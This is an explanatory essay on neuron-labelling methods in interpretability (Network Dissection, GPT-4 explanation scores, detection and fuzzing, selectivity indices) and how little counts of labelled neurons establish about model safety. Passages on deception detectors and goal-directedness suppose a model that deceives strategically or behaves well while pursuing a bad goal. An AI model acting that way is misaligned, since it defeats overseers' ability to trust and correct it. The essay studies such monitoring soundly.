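# What Population-Level Statistics over Neurons Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety

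## Neurons, labels and the claims built on counting them

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. In much of this work, researchers label individual neurons by looking at the inputs that activate each one and writing down what those inputs have in common, such as "dogs" or "legal clauses". After labelling every neuron, they can calculate statistics such as the share of neurons that respond to a given concept, or how that share changes from the network's first layer to its last.

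Safety is a large part of the motive for labelling neurons. OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* labelled every neuron in one model, with the long-term aim of detecting safety problems in the company's largest models before and after deployment. There is still a large gap between a table of labels and evidence of a safety problem, and loose vocabulary makes that gap look much smaller than it is.

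### Neurons, activations and layers

A neural network is a long calculation. An image classifier starts from the colour values of pixels and ends with a score for each category. A language model starts from a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. The calculation runs in stages, or *layers*, and each layer computes new numbers from the output of the one before. A *neuron* is one computing element of a layer. It multiplies every incoming number by a weight that training has set, sums the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. The single number that results is the neuron's *activation*:

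$$a_j = \sigma(w_j \cdot h + b_j)$$

Here $h$ is the list of incoming numbers, $w_j$ holds the weights of neuron $j$, $b_j$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

In an image classifier, "neuron" usually means a convolutional channel, which repeats the same calculation at every position in the picture, producing a small map of activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, it means one dimension of a feed-forward layer, with one activation at each token. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, while attention heads, the other main component, move information between tokens. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) counts such a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive. *Understanding AI from the Inside*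 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal case, in which a neuron's activation is large at the word "blue" and near zero everywhere else, and changing that activation shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things.

Real neurons sometimes come close. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) examined VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer matched 51 classes of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. One neuron responded to airplanes and also worked as an airplane classifier on a separate image collection, although the network had been trained without object labels.

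Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. One neuron might fire on both legal clauses and cake recipes. This is a main reason why *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) calls it naive to divide a network into single neurons, a habit it traces to the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience. A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, Anthropic's term for a network storing more features than it has dimensions. For example, a layer of 1,000 neurons might store 5,000 features as overlapping patterns of activity across many neurons, with each pattern being a direction in activation space. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

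Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo the overlap. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a list of activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$ in which almost every entry is zero, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds $h$ from $z$. Training makes the following quantity small, on average over many inputs:

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

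The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total activity in $z$, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of that activity. Each entry of $z$ is called a *latent*. If $h$ has 1,000 numbers, the autoencoder might have 16,000 latents, of which a few dozen are active at any one token, and one of these might respond only to references to the 1980s. A *unit* is either a neuron or a latent, such as the airplane neuron in VGG-16 or the latent for the 1980s.

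Latents are often easier to label than neurons, but they come from a separate training run and are not parts of the original model. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) takes no side on which is the better unit, but it notes in favour of neurons that researchers can study them without training anything else first, and can remove a neuron to test what it does.

### From labels to totals

GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, has 307,200 neurons in 48 layers of 6,400. Spending one minute on each would take a person about two and a half years of full-time work. OpenAI therefore had another model, GPT-4, write an explanation of each neuron and help score it. An *explanation score* measures how well the written explanation predicts when the neuron is active. If the explanation is "references to the 1980s", the score is close to 1 when someone who knows only that phrase can guess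 the neuron's activations on new text, and close to 0 when the guesses are no better than chance. Just over 1,000 of the explanations, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more.

*Selectivity* measures how much more strongly a unit responds to one class or concept than to others. Wilam works out a careful version for programming code. For Python's for loop, the score is a neuron's average activation at the word "for" in many real loops, minus its average where the same word appears in a comment, a string or another role, divided by the amount its activation typically varies. A score of 2 means that the neuron's average activation is higher in loops than in the other uses by twice that amount. Dividing makes scores comparable across neurons, since a raw difference of 0.5 can be large for one neuron and negligible for another. The score also depends on which loops are chosen, because activation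 varies with the prompt's length, nesting and variable names. A neuron's response to a concept is therefore a distribution over the chosen inputs.

With scores in hand, a researcher chooses a threshold. A *concept detector* is a unit whose activity matches a labelled concept better than that threshold. At a cut-off of 0.8, a unit that scores 0.81 for "dog" is a dog detector and one that scores 0.79 is not. Counting detectors gives a *population-level statistic*, which is any number that summarises many units at once. The simplest is a fraction:

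$$F = \frac{\text{number of units with a score above } \tau}{N}$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold and $N$ the number of units. If 46 of 512 units are dog detectors, $F$ is 9 percent. A mean explanation score is also a population-level statistic, and so is a trend by layer.

The 9 percent is hard to interpret alone, because some units will pass almost any threshold by chance. A *null baseline* repeats the analysis on a network without the learned structure, such as one with random weights. If 7 percent of the random network's units pass the threshold for dogs, most of the 9 percent would have appeared without training.

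### Four claims about one total

In a hypothetical case, a language model has 300,000 neurons. An automatic procedure has labeled 60 percent of them, or 180,000, and 12 of the labels mention deception. The developer wants to use these numbers to support a claim about the model's safety.

The most modest claim is that some unit in the model detects deception. One good unit is enough to make this true, so it depends on the 12 and hardly at all on the 60 percent. Their labels might be "characters lying in novels", "insurance fraud" or "bluffing at cards". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) sets a demanding observational test for such labels: the neuron should activate on all inputs that refer to the concept and on no others. Counting the labels doesn't show whether any of the 12 activates on every mention of deceit or only on the word "lie".

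Some claims compare the number of detectors in two networks. Suppose the developer's next model has 30 deception labels, up from 12. The extra 18 may reflect a real difference between the networks, but they may also appear because the procedure labelled 80 percent of the neurons this time, because it ran on different sample text, or because the new network is bigger. The totals also don't show how many such labels a network with random weights would have received. Comparisons between the layers of a single network ("ten of the twelve sit in the last third") have much the same problems.

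Another claim, importance, is that these units drive the output. Researchers have to interfere with the model to test this. *Ablation* removes a unit's contribution by setting its activity to zero or some other fixed value. For example, researchers could switch off the 12 units, put the same thousand questions to the model, and count the deceptive answers. *Steering* raises or lowers a unit's activity while the model runs, in order to change its output. Researchers could double the activity of the 12 units and check whether deceptive answers become more common.

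People tend to confuse three claims. *Detection* means that units predict a behaviour, as the 12 would if they were reliably active just before a deceptive answer. *Control* means that changing the units changes the behaviour. *Localisation* means that the behaviour is located in those units and not equally in others, so switching off a different 12 would have no comparable effect.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal, when a model declines a request, as an example. If activity in a layer predicts refusal, researchers can say that refusal is decodable there. If replacing that activity changes how often the model refuses, they can say that the intervention works under the conditions they tested. Neither result justifies calling what they found *the* refusal mechanism. In a pilot count of 186 claims from 50 papers,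 about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to unsettled terminology, not unreliable findings.

Control and localisation do differ in practice. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a coding model and identified 122 attention heads that carry information about the next step of a task. The model largely kept its ability to write the right code when they cut off all the other upper-layer heads, about 93 percent of them, from the description of that step. It also largely kept this ability when they cut off the 122 instead. The ability dropped sharply only when they widened that set to 250. The 122 heads were therefore sufficient but not necessary.

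Finding few or no neurons labelled for a behaviour does not establish that the model lacks that behaviour. Claims of absence have the most obvious appeal for safety because behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present, as Barez and colleagues point out. They list verifying an absence among the tasks that most need an analysis of the model's internals. The developer might argue that 12 labels out of 180,000 show that the model has next to no machinery for deceiving, or might hope for a count of zero in the next version. But 120,000 neurons in the invented model have no label, and a polysemantic neuron may have one label for three concepts. The labelling model may have written "persuasion" where a person would have written "manipulation", and some of what matters may lie in patterns across hundreds of neurons that cannot be recognised from any one of them. How much these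 gaps matter is an empirical question, which cannot be settled by knowing that 60 percent of neurons have labels and that 12 of those labels concern deception.

### Representing, acting on and aiming at

The word "deception" in a label is also ambiguous about the model as a whole. A language model processing a crime novel will predict the next sentence better if something in its activations tracks who is lying to whom, but a model that represents deception in this way need not be deceiving anybody.

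Researchers disagree about how much "represents" should mean. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish four properties of an internal state. It may carry information by correlating with something. That information may be useful for the task, as the layout of a maze is for a hungry rat and the texture of the walls usually is not. It may be in a format that other parts of the system could easily read. And the system may actually use it. A state can have the first three properties without affecting behaviour. By the loosest standard, which requires only information, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. By the stricter standard in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing or manipulating it changes the concept's role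 in the prediction. Harding (2023) proposed a further condition, that the activity could in principle be wrong, as when a "lie" unit fires on an honest statement, but *Representation in large language models* (2025) declines to adopt it.

Automatic labels are generally fairly loose. OpenAI says its explanations describe how a neuron's activation correlates with the input text and leave out what the neuron does downstream. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences.

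Whether a model acts on a representation is a causal question, and studying deception also requires a definition of the act. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses "strategic deception" only for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. A unit that fires on lies in novels could be inactive when a model does this. In principle, a model could also show a regular behaviour without having any unit that represents it. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks (moving one piece to open a line of attack for another) although nothing inside it represents "discovered attack", because its search finds each such move separately.

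Having a goal is a still stronger condition. Sen Sharma and colleagues define a goal as an internal state that the system commits to before acting, can realise by different means in different settings, and sustains while acting. Behaviour that looks purposeful, such as a thermostat keeping a room warm, is not enough. They found states that fit the definition for small steps in programming, such as checking a list for palindromes. Three tokens before the code for a step began, a readout of the 122 heads described the step correctly at least 90 percent of the time. Copying the heads' activity from a Python task into a C++ one made the model carry out the same step in C++ in up to 96 percent of cases. However, the prompt had spelled out these goals, so they were quite different from a hidden purpose. For deception, the equivalent would be a state that forms before the reply begins, leads to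 a false sentence in a chat and a misleading comment in a program, and lasts until the task is done. A label such as "characters lying in novels" is not evidence of any of these properties.

Watching what the model does is not enough either. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, write that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to such systems. They had a language model walk through small grids to a goal square. Some grids contained a key that opened nothing, and the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one passed a useless key, the model collected the key 67 percent of the time. The key seems to have affected the model's behaviour, but it would be odd to conclude that the model had a goal of owning keys. They argue for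 examining internal states alongside behaviour, partly because a failure may show only a lack of skill, and partly because a system with a bad goal could behave well for as long as that served the goal.

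## How a neuron is labelled and the fraction computed

Any count of concept detectors depends on a rule for deciding when a neuron matches a concept. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) proposed a rule for image classifiers that researchers still use. It compares the part of a picture where the neuron is most active with the part that shows a concept such as "dog" or "grass". If the two parts overlap enough across a large collection of pictures, the neuron gets that concept as its label.

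### Measuring the overlap

The pictures come from Broden (the "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset"), which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. It has 1,197 concepts in six categories: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole picture. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms and kept only concepts with at least ten sample pictures. Coverage is very uneven, with the average colour appearing in 59,250 pictures, the average object in 491 and the average scene in 38.

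To label neuron $k$, the procedure runs every picture through the network and records the neuron's activation at every position. It then finds the activation threshold $T_k$ that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in the collection. Each neuron has its own threshold, so every neuron counts as "on" over the same share of the collection, whether its activations are generally large or small. A convolutional channel's map of activations is much coarser than the picture, so the procedure enlarges it to the picture's size and keeps the area above the threshold. With $M_k(x)$ for that area in picture $x$, and $L_c(x)$ for the area labelled with concept $c$, the score is the *intersection over union*, or IoU:

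$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator of the IoU counts the pixels where the neuron is on and the concept is present. The denominator counts the pixels where at least one of these is true. The IoU is 1 when the two regions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example that uses whole pictures instead of pixels. A neuron fires on two dogs and a cat, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The label "pet" has an IoU of 3/3. "Dog" gets 2/3, because the neuron also fires on the cat. "Animal" gets 3/6, because the neuron does not fire on three of the animals. IoU therefore falls when a label is too narrow or too broad.

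Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept is above 0.04. If a neuron meets this threshold for several concepts, they label it with only the one that has the highest IoU. They then count the different concepts that have at least one detector, and call this the number of *unique detectors*. Suppose a layer has ten neurons, of which four match "airplane", one matches "tree", one matches "grass" and four match nothing. Six neurons are detectors, so the fraction is 60 percent, but there are only three unique detectors.

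Bau and colleagues also checked the labels with crowd workers, who saw 15 pictures with the patches that most activated a neuron highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of those patches. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the workers accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of human-written labels. This comparison covered only the 194 neurons, out of 256, that people had been able to interpret.

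### What an IoU of 0.04 requires

An IoU of 0.04 sounds very low, and a little algebra shows how low it is. Let $u$ be the share of all pixels where the neuron is on, $c$ the share that the concept covers, and $p$ the share of the neuron's active area that lies on the concept. The intersection is then $pu$ and the union is $u + c - pu$. For a cut-off $\tau$, the neuron passes when

$$\frac{pu}{u + c - pu} > \tau, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{\tau\,(u + c)}{(1 + \tau)\,u}$$

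If the neuron and the concept each cover 0.5 percent of pixels, then $p$ has to be above $0.04 \times 0.01 / (1.04 \times 0.005)$, which is about 7.7 percent. Out of every 10,000 pixels where a "dog" neuron is on, at least about 770 have to show a dog, compared with about 50 if its activity had nothing to do with dogs. A neuron at this minimum fires on dog pixels about 15 times as often as expected by chance, but about 9,230 of the 10,000 pixels show something else.

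The requirement becomes much stricter for concepts that cover more of the pictures:

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Share of the neuron's active area that must lie on it | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.6% | 46 times |
| 0.5% | 7.7% | 15 times |
| 1% | 11.5% | 12 times |
| 5% | 42% | 8 times |
| 10% | 81% | 8 times |
| 12.5% or more | cannot pass | |

The last row follows from the neuron's small active area. When a concept covers more pixels than the neuron does, the highest possible IoU is $u/c$, reached when the neuron's whole active area lies on the concept. At 12.5 percent coverage this is 0.005/0.125, exactly 0.04. If sky filled a seventh of all the pixels, a neuron active only on sky would still not count as a sky detector.

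These figures assume that the neuron is on at 0.5 percent of the pixels that enter the sum, which is not always true. Not every picture in Broden has every kind of label, so Bau and colleagues sum only over pictures with at least one label from the concept's category. For example, the score for a texture uses only the pictures with texture labels. If the neuron is on over 2 percent of those pictures' area, the limit on a concept's size rises from 12.5 to 50 percent. If it is on over 0.1 percent, the limit drops to 2.5 percent. The original figures hold for colours, because every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names. The average colour therefore covers about 9 percent of pixels, and a neuron needs to have about 74 percent of its active area on such a colour to pass.

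A neuron with a low IoU can still be a useful detector. The airplane neuron in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* had an IoU of 9 percent, but a threshold on its peak activation distinguished pictures of airplanes from other pictures with 85.6 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. The neuron only has to be strongly active somewhere in the picture to detect an airplane, while a high IoU requires its activation to cover the airplane's whole outline. This was a hand-picked example with more than twice the minimum IoU, so it is weak evidence about neurons that barely reach that minimum.

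### How the fraction moves

Raising the cut-off can only shrink the fraction, and can shrink it a lot if many neurons score close to 0.04. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports an average IoU of 0.04, plus or minus 0.03, for neurons in a ResNet, a deeper image classifier, even though its labelling method could combine concepts, as in "sky OR blue". If the scores followed a bell curve with that average and spread, half of the neurons would be detectors at a cut-off of 0.04, 37 percent at 0.05, and 16 percent at 0.07.

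The fraction also depends on the length of the concept list. A neuron's label is the best match on the list, so adding concepts can raise its top score but never lower it. Suppose that each unrelated concept independently has a one in 10,000 chance of passing the threshold for a given neuron. About 11 percent of neurons would then get a label by luck with 1,197 concepts, and about 17 percent with 1,825. The one in 10,000 rate is invented, but the fraction would grow with the list at any such rate.

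A list can also lack the concept a neuron responds to. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as a concept missing from Broden. They add that a neuron for the legs of wooden stools might fail to match "chair" because it covers so little of what Broden labels that way. Both neurons would then be counted as matching no concept.

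The list of labels affects comparisons between networks. Bau and colleagues found more unique detectors in networks trained to recognise places than in networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of pictures of objects. Their explanation is that a scene is made of several objects, so a network that classifies scenes benefits from detecting them. But *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) notes that Broden's labels suit networks trained on places better than the later layers of networks trained on ImageNet, so some of the difference may come from the labels.

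The activation threshold affects which labels neurons get. When Zhou and colleagues loosened it from the top 0.25 percent of positions to the top 4 percent, more neurons got general labels such as colours and textures. At the strict setting, one neuron responded to paintings and another to horses, but at a loose setting the best label for both was "brown". The size limit explains part of this, since at 4 percent no concept is too large to pass. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) found the same shift from objects to colours in 100 randomly chosen units, but argues that size doesn't fully explain it, because a looser threshold also increases the overlap with small concepts. On its account, neurons respond to different concepts at different levels of activation. If that is right, a single label describes only part of a neuron's range,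 and which part depends on the threshold.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, a later paper, kept the 0.04 cut-off but used the top 1 percent of positions and 1,825 concepts, and replaced Broden's annotations with outlines from a computer vision model. Its totals for VGG-16 are therefore not directly comparable with totals from 2017.

Bau and colleagues accept that the number of detectors depends on the IoU cut-off, but reply that the ordering of networks stays stable when the cut-off changes. This is a good defence of claims such as "this network has more detectors than that one", provided that both networks are tested on the same concept list, but it doesn't defend the fraction itself. The ordering can also change for reasons other than the cut-off. ResNet had the most unique detectors in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, but VGG came first when they divided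 by the number of neurons in the layer. They warn that the plain count may favour large networks, but dividing can put wide layers at a disadvantage. When they widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 neurons to 768, many more unique detectors appeared, but widening it further to 2,048 added no significant number. If the count stays flat over that second step, the ratio falls by more than 60 percent even though the network detects just as many concepts.

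*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* objects that the 0.04 cut-off is surprisingly low and unexplained, and that even the best examples shown reach an IoU of only about 30 percent. Even with this cut-off, only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Up to 37 units share the label "airplane".

The complaint about 30 percent is the weakest of these because IoU has a ceiling: if a concept covers 2 percent of pixels, a neuron that activates only on those pixels can score at most 0.25. The point about airplanes is harder to answer. Those 37 units add 37 to the number of detectors and one to the number of unique detectors, and neither total shows whether the network relies on all of them, a few or none.

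### Explain, simulate and score

Text has no outlined regions, and no list of concepts comes close to covering what a language model might track. OpenAI therefore had GPT-4 write the labels in its 2023 study of GPT-2 XL. The procedure has three steps:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 sees excerpts of text on which the neuron is strongly active, with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes one: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".
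2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 sees the explanation and some text, but not the real activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. **Score.** The procedure compares the predictions with the real activations.

The comparison uses the correlation between the real activations $a_i$ and the simulated ones $s_i$, where $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are their averages:

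$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

For example, take the explanation "references to the 1980s" and the text "The 1984 album sold well in Europe", with each word as one token. The simulator predicts 10 at "1984" and 0 everywhere else. If the real activations are 9 at "1984", 3 at "album" and 0 elsewhere, the score is 0.94. If the real activation at "Europe" is also 9, the score drops to 0.62. The score depends on the pattern of the predictions and not on their overall strength, so predicting 5 instead of 10 at "1984" would not change it.

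Oikarinen and colleagues show that OpenAI's method and Network Dissection share a structure, though they look quite different. Both take a list of a neuron's activations and a second list of how strongly a concept is present in each input, then measure how well the lists agree. The second list comes from annotated pictures in Network Dissection and from GPT-4's predictions in OpenAI's method.

The share of neurons that count as labelled depends heavily on whether any explanation is enough or only a good one. Every neuron in GPT-2 XL has an explanation, but only about 0.3 percent have one that meets a cut-off score of 0.8. OpenAI says the "vast majority" score poorly. It also found that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and it found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not understand. Even a high score is limited evidence, since *Rigorously Assessing Natural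 Language Explanations of Neurons* found high error rates among GPT-4's most confident explanations.

The totals also depend on who writes the explanations. OpenAI found that more capable models wrote explanations that scored higher on average, but that people's explanations still scored higher than GPT-4's. Asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its explanations also raised the scores. A low score can therefore mean either that the neuron has no short description or that the explainer failed to find one.

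A developer can raise the fraction of well-explained neurons just by generating more candidate descriptions for each neuron. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, 2024) describes all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, using the description with the best simulation score out of 25 candidates for each neuron. In one example with five candidates, four scored 0.28 or less, while the fifth, which said that the neuron responds to word fragments such as "ab" in "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. With a cut-off of 0.8, this neuron would not count as well explained without the fifth candidate. Across neurons, the best score rose with the number of candidates, following an almost perfect power law.

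The work cost about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model. On a sample that people also described by hand, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. Choi and colleagues used a different simulator and different text from OpenAI, so comparing the two sets of scores can't show whether Llama's neurons are easier to explain. Their denominator is also unusual because each neuron gets two descriptions, since activations in this model can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. One neuron had "east" and "eastern" among its highest activations and places in the Pacific Northwest among its lowest. Whether it counts as one detector or two is a matter of convention.

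### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is slow because the simulator has to predict a number for every token, which is a serious problem for sparse autoencoders, since they can have millions of latents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) replaces the numbers with yes-or-no questions. Latents are inactive on almost all tokens, so the main thing to predict is whether a latent is active at all.

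In *detection*, a language model reads a description of a latent and a set of excerpts, and predicts which excerpts activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model predicts whether those tokens activate the latent. Given the description "words for returning or going back", the model would predict in detection whether "they were forced to retreat" activates the latent, and in fuzzing whether the marked word "retreat" does.

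A description's detection and fuzzing scores can differ. It can do well on detection if it identifies the right kind of passage, even if it names the wrong word. If it names a common word but not the contexts in which that word matters, it can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score.

Detection and fuzzing cost much less than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents, with Llama 70B as the scorer and 100 excerpts per latent, costs $588 with detection and $676 with fuzzing. Simulation costs $3,600 if the simulator predicts all the tokens in one pass, and $18,700 if it predicts them one at a time. The two cheaper methods also agreed with human judgement about as well as simulation did. Across 81 descriptions that people had rated, the rank correlation with the ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60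 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

Latents scored much higher than neurons in these tests. Neurons scored better when Paulo and colleagues counted only the most active ones at each token, but still well below latents. The fraction of well-explained latents and the fraction of well-explained neurons are therefore different statistics, even for the same model.

The fraction also depends on which units are counted. In a sample of 10 million tokens, an average of 15 percent of the latents in each layer of one large autoencoder never activated, and 30 percent activated no more than 200 times. With text closer to the model's training data, these figures fell to 1 and 15 percent. A latent that never activates cannot get a description. Excluding such latents from the denominator raises the fraction, while including them makes it depend on the choice of text.

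### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use IoU to label neurons in vision models. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces human annotation with segmentation models that can outline any concept a user names. Researchers using these models don't need a fixed list of concepts like Broden, so whoever computes the fraction also has to choose the list. In one of the paper's comparisons, labels from human annotation had an average IoU of 0.294, and labels from five such models had averages between 0.306 and 0.316.

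OpenAI's explanation prompt is also still in use. Neuronpedia, a public website that collects labels for units, offers a version that works with newer models. For one unit in GPT-2 Small, GPT-4 Turbo produced the label "words that indicate personal names or locations". GPT-5's label, produced with the same type of prompt, described mentions of a particular basketball player and runs of repeated numerals. The site shows no score for either label. A search for units about places would find this one by its older label but probably not by its newer one.

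Simulation, detection and fuzzing are now common ways to score latents, along with *purity*, which measures whether a latent's high activations occur only on the concept in its description. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how stable all four scores are. They scored latents from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing the source of the text, the random sample of excerpts, the model that writes the explanations and the wording of the explanations. Together these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the autoencoder did. For simulation scores on Pythia, the random sample alone accounted for 59 percent of the variation and the design for less than 7 percent.

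Detection was the most stable score overall, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on fuzzing alone. They measured reliability on a scale where 1 means that each latent keeps its score from run to run, and values below 0.5 count as poor. When they only reworded the explanations for Pythia, detection had a reliability of 0.82 and fuzzing 0.24. Fuzzing still agreed well with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' test. Both results can be true because a score can follow human judgement across a set of descriptions and still change when someone rephrases them. No score did well when the random sample changed. On Pythia, detection fell to 0.18, fuzzing was at 0.35, and simulation and purity were close to zero.

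The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text. But when van der Ben and colleagues drew a new sample from the same source, the ten latents with the highest detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as two random selections would. A mean score can therefore be repeatable even when the list of best-explained latents is not, which matters to anyone who wants to choose particular latents to monitor.

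## What selectivity and explanation scores leave out

Even a perfectly repeatable score can be high for the wrong reason. This is easy to see with the class selectivity index that Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted from neuroscience. They took a neuron's average activity for each class of picture, found the class with the highest average, $\mu_{max}$, and compared it with the average over all other classes, $\mu_{-max}$:

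$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

The index is 0 when a neuron's average activity is the same for every class and 1 when only one class activates it. At 0.5, the neuron is three times as active on average for its top class as for the others, and at 0.9 it is nineteen times as active.

Morcos and colleagues caution that a neuron with a little information about every class would get a low selectivity index. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activity narrows down which class an input belongs to. Networks trained with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activity during training, had neurons with much lower selectivity but higher mutual information than networks trained without it. A fall in average selectivity is therefore not evidence that a layer's neurons carry less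 information about the classes.

### When an average hides the peaks

A high index can also mislead. Suppose class A has 50 images, each of which gives a neuron an activity of 1. The other classes have 50,000 images in total, of which 1 percent give an activity of 5 and the rest give 0. The average for the others is 0.05, so the index is

$$\frac{1 - 0.05}{1 + 0.05} \approx 0.90$$

By this measure the neuron is highly selective for class A. But 500 images from other classes activate it five times as strongly as any image of A, so none of the 100 images that activate it most belongs to A. The 500 images have to be spread over many classes, because a class of 50 images that contained ten of them would have the same average as A. The index is still high because it uses only averages, and 49,500 zeros keep the average for the other classes low.

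Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found neurons like this in AlexNet. They recorded about 5,200 of its hidden neurons on the 721,536 pictures that the network classified correctly. Of the 100 pictures that most activated the neuron with the highest index, 0.94, only 11 belonged to its top class. This share, which they call *precision*, was therefore 0.11 for that neuron, and it was 0.01 for another neuron with an index of 0.93.

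The number of neurons that count as highly selective depends heavily on the measure. Of the 2,239 neurons analysed in the last hidden layer, 1,487 (66 percent) had an index above 0.9, but only 14 (0.6 percent) had a precision above 0.9. A neuron can also have a high index for more than one class. The average index in this layer was 0.848 for each neuron's best class and 0.831 for its second best. One neuron had an index of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but its highest precision was for orangutans.

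The index can also be too low. If a neuron's activity is about 0.9 for one class and 0.8 for every other, the index is only 0.06, even if the 100 images that activate it most all come from that one class.

Precision is also incomplete, because it covers only the images that activate a neuron most. For one AlexNet neuron, 59 of the top 60 images showed monarch butterflies. But the collection had 1,241 monarchs, so a threshold at that level misses 95 percent of them, and 72 monarchs did not activate the neuron at all. With a lower threshold, chosen to balance misses against false alarms, about 99 percent of the images above it showed something else. Monarchs make up less than 0.2 percent of the collection, so even at a modest false alarm rate, false alarms far outnumber them. A deception monitor that worked like this neuron would either miss nearly every case or raise an alarm mostly on honest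 text.

Gale and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind have no object detectors in their hidden layers, though they accept that how selective a neuron must be to count as a detector is partly a matter of terminology. They also examined neurons that Network Dissection had classed as bus detectors based on IoU. In GoogLeNet, another image classifier, the neuron with the highest IoU for "bus" was on average about three times as active for pictures of buses as for other pictures. But in a set of 100,000 pictures, 300 of which showed buses, none of the 100 that activated the neuron most showed a bus.

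They then tested whether people could interpret AlexNet's neurons. For each neuron, they used an image generator to produce 100 pictures that activated it strongly. Five or six volunteers looked at each set and said whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common, and if so, which one.

| Layer | "Yes" answers | Neurons where at least 80% of people said yes | Of those, people's answer matched the class with the highest index |
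|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 22% | 4% | 0% |
| First fully connected layer | 21% | 3% | 19% |
| Output layer | 71% | 59% | 95% |

People saw dogs in the pictures generated for one convolutional neuron, but the class with the highest index was "monitor". Generated pictures can be hard to recognise, which may account for some of the "no" answers. But the generator worked well for the output neurons, each of which was trained to represent one class, so that difficulty can't easily explain the much worse results for hidden neurons.

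### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Written explanations have a parallel problem. Oikarinen and colleagues treat an explanation as a prediction of when the neuron will be active. *Recall* is then the share of the neuron's active inputs that fit the explanation, and *precision* is the share of inputs fitting the explanation that activate the neuron. (What Gale and colleagues call precision is a form of recall in this vocabulary.)

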